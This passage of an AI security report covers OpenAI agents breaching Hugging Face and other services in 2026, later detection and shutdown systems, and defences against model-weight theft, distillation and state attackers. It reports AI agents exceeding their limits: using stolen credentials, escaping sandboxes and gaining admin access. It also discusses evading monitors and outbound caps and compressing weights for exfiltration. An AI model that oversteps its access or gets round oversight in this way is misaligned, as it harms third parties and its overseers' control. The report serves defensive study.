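OpenAI (2026) later reported that, in the same incident, the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read the other two. OpenAI did not name the services, so it is unclear whether Modal was one of them.

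### Ten days before OpenAI took responsibility

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage; it makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 9 July | An agent takes over the application at Modal |
| 11 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and begins containing it |
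| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face detected the attack first. It uses a language model to sort through its security alerts, and it recognised the attack by connecting several of them. Vectra AI, which sells detection software, stresses that no single alert revealed the intrusion.

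OpenAI's security team did discover the activity internally, as the company wrote in its first statement, but only three days after Hugging Face had published its notice. According to the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them.

OpenAI published its admission a day after making the connection, so most of the delay came earlier. Hugging Face had said in its notice that the agents appeared to use software built for security research, which could have prompted any laboratory running such tests to check its own records. OpenAI also had its own warning from May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant it was. The company now accepts that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

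OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved the monitoring with this incident in mind, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would catch a different incident.

### What Hugging Face changed

Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in. It rebuilt the affected servers, which is safer than trying to find and delete everything an intruder has left. It replaced the stolen credentials, began replacing others as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens. GDS, by contrast, took sixteen months from the first warning to reset its customers' passwords.

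The company also tightened the rules for what may run on its clusters. This addresses how far the agents spread once they got in, which fixing the dataset flaws alone would not do. Hugging Face has to process files from strangers, so someone will probably find another flaw in the software that handles them. The servers that process these files should therefore hold no credentials for the rest of the network.

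The agents had moved through the clusters over a weekend, when fewer people are usually watching. At Hugging Face, a serious alert now reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. The company also hired outside investigators and reported the breach to law enforcement before it knew that another AI company's test had caused the attack.

### Commercial models that refused to read the logs

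Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine. At a minute each, they would have taken one analyst over 280 hours. The company gave the work to AI agents, which reconstructed the attack in hours.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender examining an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, and ran it on its own computers. GLM-5.2 comes from Z.AI, one of the Chinese companies that US agencies later accused of distilling American models.

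Running the model in-house also kept the logs, and the stolen credentials in them, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. For an AI cluster, keeping that model on separate machines would be sensible, because an intruder who controls the cluster might interfere with the analysis.

OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider use of its models. Such a programme would help more if companies could join before an attack, but they would still have to send sensitive logs to an outside provider. Hugging Face did not argue for removing the safeguards, which also hinder real attackers.

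### The August pause

OpenAI had to secure the environment the agents had come from. It stopped its leading models from doing research that involved running code or using internet tools, then let jobs resume one by one as it secured them. It also deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold. The Hugging Face breach was one reason, and another was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy.

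OpenAI separated risky jobs more strictly and arranged its networks so that one breach should not be enough to reach the internet. It also expanded its monitoring, which had not covered the July tests. Detectors now check a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff must pause the job if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The checks use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work they monitor.

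An hour may still be too long for a fast agent, but it would have been short enough to prevent much of the spread at Hugging Face. The investigators rely partly on a model's written reasoning. Fortune (2026) cites research, including some by Anthropic, showing that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

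### The September incident

The new arrangements failed on 20 September, in an incident unrelated to Hugging Face. An agent in a training run was searching what should have been an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

OpenAI had been slow to notice July's breach. In September its monitoring flagged a breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

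| | July incident | September incident |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents reached | Hugging Face, an application at Modal, accounts on other services and OpenAI's own research network | A public chatbot service |
| Time from internet access to an effective alert | 11 days, counting from 8 July | 15 minutes |
| What OpenAI paused | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
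| Length of the pause | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | 11 days, ending on 1 October |

Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the date on which the second pause ended. OpenAI admitted that its safety case, a structured argument that the run was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring safety cases before any such frontier run continues. The September failure shows that somebody also has to test their assumptions.

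### Training without live internet access

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Campbell (2026) reported the decision on 23 October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* included it in the company's wider safety rules on 18 November. The rule covers only training, so released models can still use the internet for customers.

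The September run was already using a stored copy of the web, so the rule depends on how well OpenAI enforces it. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company added several layers of isolation and had its strongest models attack them. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. Finding several gaps in testing suggests that others may remain.

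The company now also stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt any research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. With September's 15-minute detection time, an automatic stop would have ended the breach in under 16 minutes instead of about two hours and 45 minutes.

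The models also stop if Control Room itself fails. This is the right choice for containment, but it has a drawback similar to that of automatic cooling shutdowns. An attacker who disabled Control Room could halt research across the company.

### How serious the July incident was

OpenAI called the July events "an unprecedented cyber incident" and a "warning shot". Some security companies considered the attack less novel. Elastic, which sells detection software, described the agents' path through Hugging Face as familiar and said its rules were already designed to detect such behaviour. Vectra AI wrote that "the attack is not the novel part" and focused more on what happened to the defenders' tools.

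Both companies benefit if people believe existing products can deal with AI attackers, but their point about the methods is fair, since human intruders also steal credentials and move from server to server. However, the agents used previously unknown flaws and kept going for days without a person directing them.

Other critics thought OpenAI had understated the event. AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the company might already have crossed its own red lines. Under its policy, a model reaches the Critical level if, among other things, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The disagreement is largely about whether Hugging Face counts as well defended and whether the attack was new enough. OpenAI's August announcement raised the possibility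 of a Critical rating for Astra, not for the model behind the intrusion.

The company also disclosed the details gradually. It published a technical report on 26 August, alongside an independent one from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) still found important matters that the company had not disclosed.

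The second group of critics has a strong case because, even if the methods were familiar, OpenAI did not realise for more than a week that its own models were attacking another company. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had since disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

### A cluster as the source of an attack

An AI cluster can therefore be the origin of an intrusion as well as its target, and in July OpenAI's research network was both. While some agents were breaking into Hugging Face, others were working their way into OpenAI's systems and eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring.

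A developer needs to be able to trace an attack back to one of its jobs and stop that job quickly. This is harder in a rented data centre, because the victim may see only the operator's network addresses and complain to the operator. The operator does not know what the developer's models are doing. The lease should name someone at the developer who can stop a job at any hour.

Outbound limits, which cap how much data may leave a network in a given time, can slow the theft of model weights. They now have a second purpose, since they can also help keep a model's agents from attacking other companies. The purposes overlap because an agent with administrator access might itself copy weights out of the cluster. OpenAI is further restricting access to its weights as part of its response.

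But a limit designed to protect weights will not necessarily contain an agent, because attacks require sending very little data. If each of the 17,000 events at Hugging Face involved sending 10 kilobytes, the total would be 170 megabytes. A cap that made stealing two terabytes of weights take a year would still allow about 5.5 gigabytes out each day. The entire attack would use about 45 minutes' worth of that allowance, so the developer also has to control where the data can go.

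## Limiting what can leave: defences against copying model weights

Limits on outbound data are well suited to slowing the theft of model weights, though they may not contain an AI agent. Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025 with its Claude Opus 4 model, as part of the safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

The safeguards included more than 100 new security controls, many of them standard practice at careful companies. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights must sign in with a physical key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval, which soon expires. Outbound limits slow all data leaving the protected systems where the weights are kept, and security systems can block traffic that looks like a theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these limits as more unusual and experimental, and calls the first version "preliminary".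 It says the limits turn the size of the weights into "a security advantage". To build them, Anthropic also had to find out what data was leaving its systems, which made intrusions easier to detect.

### How a cap buys time

The time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the rate at which it can leave:

time = size ÷ rate

A model with one trillion parameters, or weights, takes up one terabyte (8 trillion bits) if each parameter is stored in one byte. Copying it at 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second takes about 22 hours.

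| Rate | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second, with no cap | About 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | About 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | About 93 days |

The delay is useful only if someone is likely to notice the theft while it is in progress. If defenders had a 1 per cent chance of noticing it each day, they would catch about three in five thefts that took 93 days, but fewer than one in a hundred that took 22 hours.

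The cap must also apply to all exits combined. If ten sites hold the same model and each has its own limit of 1 megabit a second, a thief who has broken into all of them can take a different tenth from each and have the whole model in about nine days. The equipment that enforces the cap should be separate from the servers, because an intruder who controls a server can change its settings.

Outbound limits conflict with the off-site backups that would protect a training run from a fire like the one in Daejeon. At 1 megabit a second, the 14-terabyte checkpoint in the earlier example would take about three and a half years to send. The developer therefore needs an exception for the backup link, which should carry only encrypted files to a single fixed address. A thief could also try to use any exception to get data out. In 2025 Anthropic said it was still working to reduce the exceptions and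 bypasses to its controls.

### Anthropic's limits since 2025

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic listed ten notable controls, starting with limits on outbound data meant to make copying "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. The limits were still on the list in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the next edition. But Anthropic had blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six. It doesn't appear to have published the maximum transfer rate either, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

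Anthropic designed the ASL-3 controls to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The controls are not meant to stop states that target the company specifically, or insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. In August Anthropic said that no leading AI developer, itself included, could yet withstand such attackers. It has also written that it may eventually have to move its weights to networks with no outside connection, and that limits on outbound data help it prepare for that move.

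### Compressing the weights before stealing them

A thief can partly get around the cap by compressing the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies how much smaller the file can be made. It assumes that the intruder has already broken into a server that answers users' requests and can read the weights there. The intruder cannot enter the building with a portable drive, so the weights have to leave over the network.

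Companies already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but only as far as the compressed model still runs fast and well. A thief doesn't need the compressed version to run at all, because he can repair it later on his own computers. The researchers' method has three stages:

1. **Compression.** The program divides the weights into small groups and builds a table of typical groups. For each real group it stores only the number of the closest entry in the table, then repeats the process on the remaining error.
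2. **Rebuilding.** After the transfer, the program uses the table to reconstruct approximate weights.
3. **Repair.** Further training restores much of the lost quality. For the smaller of the two models tested, this took about 0.01 per cent as much text as the original training.

The table gives the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gets about 25 per cent. The original weights take 16 bits each.

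| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion parameters | 16 (original) | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 16 (original) | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight, rounded to 16-fold compression in the paper. The larger one lost 22 points at 1.5 bits, but it received only a twentieth as much repair training, so it is unclear whether more training would have closed the gap. At about 3 bits, an existing compression method did just as well.

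The paper's most alarming figure is 160-fold compression of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, to 0.1 bits per weight. The researchers measured how close the compressed weights were to the originals but did not test how well the resulting model worked, so the figure is not yet evidence that a thief would end up with a useful model. The paper's suggestion that larger models are easier to compress may well still be right.

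The original models in the paper use 16 bits per weight, but the one-terabyte example already uses 8. Compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight would therefore shrink the file about sevenfold, half the reduction factor for a 16-bit model.

| Version of the example model | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1,000 gigabytes | 22 hours | 93 days |
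| 1.15 bits per weight | 144 gigabytes | 3.2 hours | 13 days |
| 0.1 bits per weight, if the model still worked | 12.5 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

With the same 1 per cent daily chance of detection, the defenders would now catch only about one theft in eight at the lower rate. To make the theft take 93 days again, they would have to lower the cap to about 144 kilobits a second. A developer should therefore base its cap on the size of the smallest useful version of the model, not the size of the file on its disks.

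### Making stolen weights less useful

Brown and colleagues also tested three ways of changing the weights themselves. The simplest, extra training to make the weights harder to compress, increased their compressed size by only 3 to 10 per cent. In the example, this would lengthen a 13-day theft to 14 or 15 days.

Another defence regularly rewrites the weights in a mathematically equivalent form. The model gives the same answers, but pieces copied on different days no longer fit together. But the researchers found that a thief could convert the pieces back to a standard form. They got a single layer working with few resources, though recovering a whole model this way seemed much harder.

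They favour a forensic watermark, which is a hidden message in the weights that records where and when the developer deployed that copy. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the message was still fully readable after modest further training. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it, and heavy compression might damage it.

A watermark could show which site a stolen copy of the weights came from, but it does not prevent theft, and the developer must get hold of the copy to check it. That might happen if a criminal sold the weights, but if a state ran the model in secret, the developer would have nothing to examine.

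### Why the cap can't be zero

A cluster that only trains a model can have a very low cap, apart from its backups, but a service that answers users has to send data out all day. The paper estimates that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. For 100 million users, that is 3 terabytes a day, the size of three copies of the example model. A cap that just met this demand would still leave an intruder plenty of room to send out weights disguised as answers.

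The paper models such a theft by assuming that the intruder controls 200,000 user accounts and can hide stolen data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. The target model has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, roughly matching an estimate for GPT-4. The times below follow from these assumptions.

| What each account receives per day | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
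|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, with 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4.5 hours |

Model weights can be stolen faster from servers that also send out images and speech, because these contain far more data than text. An operator can generate images and speech on separate servers, so that only text leaves the servers holding the language model and their outbound data can be capped more tightly.

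The estimated theft times with compression are probably too favourable to the thief. Compressing 32-fold leaves half a bit per weight, and the small model had already lost eight points at 0.58 bits. The paper also assumes that the daily chance of detection stays at 0.1 per cent however much the intruder sends, and it leaves out the computation needed for compression, which the defenders might notice.

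### Checking that answers come from the model

Software can check that outgoing data looks like text, but a skilled intruder will make hidden data look like text too. A stronger test, called inference verification, is to check whether the model would have produced that output. Brown and colleagues cite 2025 work on it by Rinberg and others.

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, and an intruder can hide data in those choices. To prevent this, the developer can make the server take its random numbers from a recorded list. A separate machine can then repeat a request with the same numbers and compare its answer with the one the server sent out. If the two clearly differ, someone may have tampered with the server.

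The second machine needs to repeat only a small sample. To steal the 144-gigabyte version of the example model by hiding data in a tenth of each page, a thief would have to alter about 480 million pages. A check of one page in 100,000 would include about 4,800 of the altered ones.

The comparison cannot be exact, because chips sometimes produce slightly different results for the same request. An intruder could therefore still hide some data, and a strict test will raise false alarms. The checking machine also needs its own copy of the weights, stored where the intruder cannot reach it, so the developer has one more copy to protect.

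### Confidential computing on AI chips

Outbound limits assume that the intruder can already read the weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that, even if the intruder controls the rest of the server or works for its operator. Microsoft adopted it for its consumer signing service after the theft of a signing key. For a model in a rented data centre, it works roughly as follows:

1. **Delivery.** The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the site but keeps the key.
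2. **Protected start.** The server starts a sealed environment. The main processor encrypts whatever that environment writes to memory, and the AI chip refuses outside programs access to its own memory. The two also encrypt the data they send each other.
3. **Proof.** The processor and the AI chip each compute a fingerprint of the software they are running. They sign it with secret keys that the manufacturer built in.
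4. **Check.** The developer's key server verifies the signatures and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.
5. **Release.** If everything matches, the key server sends the key in a form that only the sealed environment can read. The weights are decrypted inside it. If anything differs, the operator has a file it can't read.

The developer can choose to approve only software that answers requests and has no function for exporting weights. A flaw in that software could still let an intruder in, so a limit on outbound data remains useful.

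Model weights are less well protected on the AI chip than on the main processor. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that current AI chips control who may read their main memory but do not encrypt its contents, because decrypting the weights at every step would slow the model too much. Someone who got past the access control, for example by probing the hardware, could read the weights directly.

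Confidential computing also adds about 10 to 20 per cent to response times, by their account, and most services that run models don't use it. Every machine involved has to support it, because a single machine that doesn't breaks the protection for the whole group. The largest protected unit they describe is one rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. A training run over thousands of chips would span many racks, and the developer would have to encrypt the traffic between them in some other way.

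Experts consider confidential computing important despite these limits. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research, ranks it fourth in importance among measures for AI security. Eighth is a tamper-proof module that would protect weights as a hardware security module protects keys, though no one has designed one yet.

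### Attacks by people who can touch the server

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks on confidential computing, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each case they opened a server and put a small, inexpensive device between the main processor and its memory. They did not have to break the encryption, because the processors they attacked encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time, so someone watching the connection can recognise repeated values. Someone who can also interfere with the connection can feed old data back to the processor.

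WireTap and TEE.fail recovered the secret keys that processors use to sign their proofs. Anyone with such a key can forge a proof that an ordinary machine is sealed, and the developer's key server will then release the key that decrypts the weights. Storm-0558 similarly used a signing key it had obtained to forge sign-in tokens.

Intel and AMD, which make the processors, replied that attacks requiring physical access were outside the threat model for these products. They had designed the products mainly to stop hostile software, and encryption that resisted such devices would slow large memories down. But many customers want confidential computing because they don't fully trust the company that runs the building, whose technicians can open the servers.

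Locks and guards are still needed even when the weights are encrypted. A developer in a rented hall needs cameras on its racks, seals on its servers and a second person present whenever someone opens a server. Otherwise, an intruder could use a stolen portal password to order "remote hands" work and get a device installed without entering the building. New servers also need inspection, because someone could add a device before delivery. The developer's key server should accept proofs only from machines on a list, all in buildings the developer has checked, because a valid signature does not show where a machine is.

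*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, similarly argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the cloud companies that host them. It concludes that Anthropic has probably broken a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to withstand corporate spies at those companies. Anthropic says it requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, but outsiders can't tell how well the partners apply them.

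### CloakLM: scattering the weights in memory

Jain and colleagues developed CloakLM for the case where someone can copy an AI chip's memory or listen to its connection with the rest of the server. Software normally stores a model's weights in long unbroken stretches and loads the layers in order. A thief with a raw copy of the memory can use that order to put the model back together. CloakLM removes it in three ways:

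- It fills the idle capacity of the connection to the chip with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone copying data over it.
- It loads the layers in random order.
- It scatters the weights over random places in the chip's memory and can move them again while the model runs.

The server keeps a map of where everything is, so the model works as before.

In the researchers' tests, CloakLM cut the share of the weights' address ranges stored in unbroken stretches from over 90 per cent to under 3 per cent. They rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time with it. They also simulated an attack on the connection in software, using a small program that sorts inputs into two classes. The thief's copy of the program was right about half the time, no better than chance.

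The researchers measured no slowdown in the model's answers as long as they moved the weights only about once every 1,500 processing steps. Start-up took about nine seconds longer for a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 seconds longer for one with 30 billion.

The extra traffic raised the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over eight minutes. A thief who has attached equipment to a server can easily wait that long, so most of the protection comes from the scattering.

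That protection depends on the thief not finding another way to sort the pieces. The researchers' simulated thief tried different orders until the model gave a known correct answer, an approach that soon becomes hopeless as the number of pieces grows. A cleverer thief might look for statistical patterns that show which pieces belong together. The researchers accept that determined attackers may eventually defeat the method, and say they want to make theft more expensive.

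CloakLM also depends on the server's own software being trustworthy. Anyone who controls the operating system, or gets the same access as the software that runs the model, can read the map. CloakLM can therefore supplement confidential computing but not replace it. The tests used one or two chips at a time, and the method does not cover training.

### Ways around these defences

None of these measures stops someone who is allowed to handle the weights from stealing them. A network cap does not prevent a person from carrying out a copy on a drive, and the 144-gigabyte version of the example model would fit on a memory stick.

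An outsider can also misuse a model without copying its weights, as the people who used Anthropic's Mythos without permission did. A thief can get around all these defences without breaking in by using distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" and needs only the teacher's answers. Developers often use distillation legitimately to train small models from their own larger ones. A teacher's written reasoning is the most valuable material for a rival, because a student can learn the steps from it as well as the result.

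Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns against Claude by seven Chinese companies. The table lists the five for which Anthropic published totals.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.AI | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
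| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic competes with these companies, but the US agencies' warning in September also named all of them except Xiaomi, according to MeriTalk. The campaigns relied on thousands of fraudulent accounts. Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the exchanges. This sent some of those customers' private data to Anthropic.

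An outbound limit doesn't help against distillation attacks, because useful answers take up little space. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects about 10,000 transcripts and clearly improves the student model. At 100 kilobytes each, those transcripts would total one gigabyte, which would take a little over two hours to send under a cap of 1 megabit a second. Output checking doesn't help either, since the answers do come from the model.

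Brown and colleagues note that a student model usually remains much weaker than its teacher, so distillation gives a thief less than the weights would. It can still save a rival a lot of research. Anthropic also found that a student can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either subject, and that it does not inherit the teacher's safeguards.

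Anthropic tries to link fraudulent accounts to the organisation behind them so it can ban a whole network at once. It can also require suspicious users to prove their identity. But when it banned Alibaba's first group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another group.

Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. On Anthropic's Fable 5 model, a smaller model also shortens Claude's remarks between steps of a long task. Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on the resulting transcripts. Those models gained clearly less in coding and hacking, while the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

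Stronger protection for one model can also lead attackers to target other models. Z.AI gave up trying to collect hacking skills from Fable, then turned to an older Claude model and to a model from another American company because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

Anthropic expects a similar effect on the theft of weights, which would become more attractive as distillation becomes harder and more expensive. A developer that tightens its defences against distillation therefore has more reason to lower its outbound limits too.

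## Designs and standards for AI data centres that states would attack

Since 2024, several groups have published designs and standards for data centres meant to withstand the state attackers that Anthropic says it can't yet stop. Most of these documents are drafts, and no operator appears to have finished a site that meets any of them.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

Work on these standards began with RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which introduced the five security levels. The report draws on interviews with 32 people, including six government specialists in information security and 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from using a stolen password to bribing an employee. It includes an attack if someone had carried it out in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts vouched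 for cases that remain secret.

RAND sorted attackers into five classes, one for each security level.

| Class of attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| Professionals making a moderate effort | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| Leading state agencies, standard operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
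| Leading state agencies, top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The experts then estimated how feasible each attack was for each class, and RAND roughly averaged their answers, so the scores are informed judgements. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the estimates they disagreed with.

The measures RAND urged first were fairly ordinary. It said developers should keep all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, let fewer people reach them, and harden the interfaces through which staff use the model. It also said they should run insider-threat programmes, hire outside experts to attack their systems, and adopt confidential computing. Anthropic's 2025 controls include some of these measures. Later projects have added protection against sabotage and measures that only a government could take.

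### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, works on Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level. Its members include security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports more than 50 participants, and by March 2026 the technical group alone had about 100. That month the Task Force published version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard.

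Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 requirements as an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Many high-security organisations already use the catalogue, so they can see exactly what SL5 would add. Each control has a code and often a blank for the organisation to fill in. Control PE-2(3), for example, restricts who may walk around a site unescorted but lets the organisation choose the condition. The overlay requires the highest of five staff clearances.

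The first version covers only what companies must plan years ahead, such as shielded halls, which take years to build, and chip security features, which must be in the design before the maker sends it to the factory. It leaves out measures such as password rules, which a company can change in a day. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. A developer that prepared now could choose later whether to accept the daily restrictions.

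The main intended user is a company whose AI models do much of its research. Such a company would earn more from what its models discover than from selling access to them, so it could afford to cut them off from the internet, unlike a company that depends on selling that access.

### A network inside a network

The standard calls for a network with no connection to any outside network. Smaller "weight enclaves" inside it hold the models that need SL5 protection and every machine that reads their weights.

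Suppose a researcher wants to study how a model stores facts, which requires direct access to the weights. She writes the program on the wider secure network, because the standard bans interactive programming inside an enclave. The program can run in the enclave only after colleagues test it and the company signs it cryptographically. The results come out through a link whose hardware limits its speed. Experiments that models design themselves run in confined machines outside the enclave, away from the weights.

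Each enclave has to fit in one building. If two enclaves need to exchange more than the link allows, staff must carry encrypted drives between them. This would severely constrain training one model at several sites. A trillion-parameter model's update is about two terabytes at 16 bits per number. Sites exchanging updates every 30 seconds would make 2,880 exchanges a day, whereas a courier might manage one. Thiergart and colleagues suggest daily exchanges for some reinforcement learning but call the idea speculative. They accept that training across several sites may prove infeasible.

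The wider secure network can span several cities. The standard requires two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, at each end of a link between sites. If each device independently had a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious hidden flaw, the chance that both did would be 1 in 400.

Using devices from two suppliers protects against a mistake made by only one of them, but not against a weakness in mathematics that both devices use. The findings that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 concerned weaknesses of the shared kind. A second device would therefore add more protection if it came from a different maker and also used a different mathematical method. One of the standard's three main open questions is whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a leading state.

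### Rooms that keep signals in

All the equipment on the secure network must be in "Red Zones", rooms built to a version of the rules that US intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from following an employee in. Staff may not bring in phones or other wireless devices.

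Computers give off faint radio signals and draw varying amounts of power, and a nearby spy with good equipment may be able to use these to work out what they are processing. Ordinary data centres ignore this threat, but racks that hold the protected models need shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model could deliberately vary these emissions to send messages out.

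A secure meeting room needs only a few ducts and cables, but a hall that uses hundreds of megawatts needs large power lines and cooling pipes through its walls, and each could leave a gap in the shield. The draft also lets a company's security chief certify the company's own building, whereas government agencies accredit their own secure rooms. The draft says that the level of assurance this gives is uncertain.

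### Chips that don't trust their servers

An SL5 chip would control its own memory and block the server from accessing it, even if an intruder had full control of the server. It would run only signed code, encrypt what it sent to other chips and prove its identity before exchanging data. It would detect physical tampering and might erase its secrets in response.

Existing chips fall short of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code checks on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the server's main processor. Researchers have shown that someone with physical access can attack such areas.

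Signed code leaves another gap. An intruder could alternate between two legitimate programs, one that copies a block of numbers and one that sends out a result, to send out the weights block by block. To prevent this, the chip could accept operations only in an approved order. Developers could also merge many small operations into one larger program that experts have checked. They wouldn't need the chip maker's help to do this, but their software would become more complicated.

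Under the standard, buyers should write the security features into their contracts while the chip is still being designed, because once it is on sale they can only choose from what already exists. They should also test a sample on delivery.

### Staff with clearances

The standard sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office work to custody of the weights. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. At the two highest levels, investigators also interview the employee and people who know them. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

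Only people at the highest level may be in a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, must approve any important operation on the weights. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them.

Linwei Ding would have broken several of these rules at Google. From the middle level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and Ding hid a job offer and a company of his own in China. But he also signed a false declaration that he had deleted Google's files, so rules that rely on self-reporting would probably not have stopped him. The two-person requirement would have been a greater obstacle, at least for weights.

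Companies can search only records they can legally access, not intelligence files, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely they monitor staff. It is also unclear how they should screen foreign employees to the same standard. Thiergart and colleagues describe their scheme as the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, and leave open whether it is enough.

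### RAND's site for answering questions

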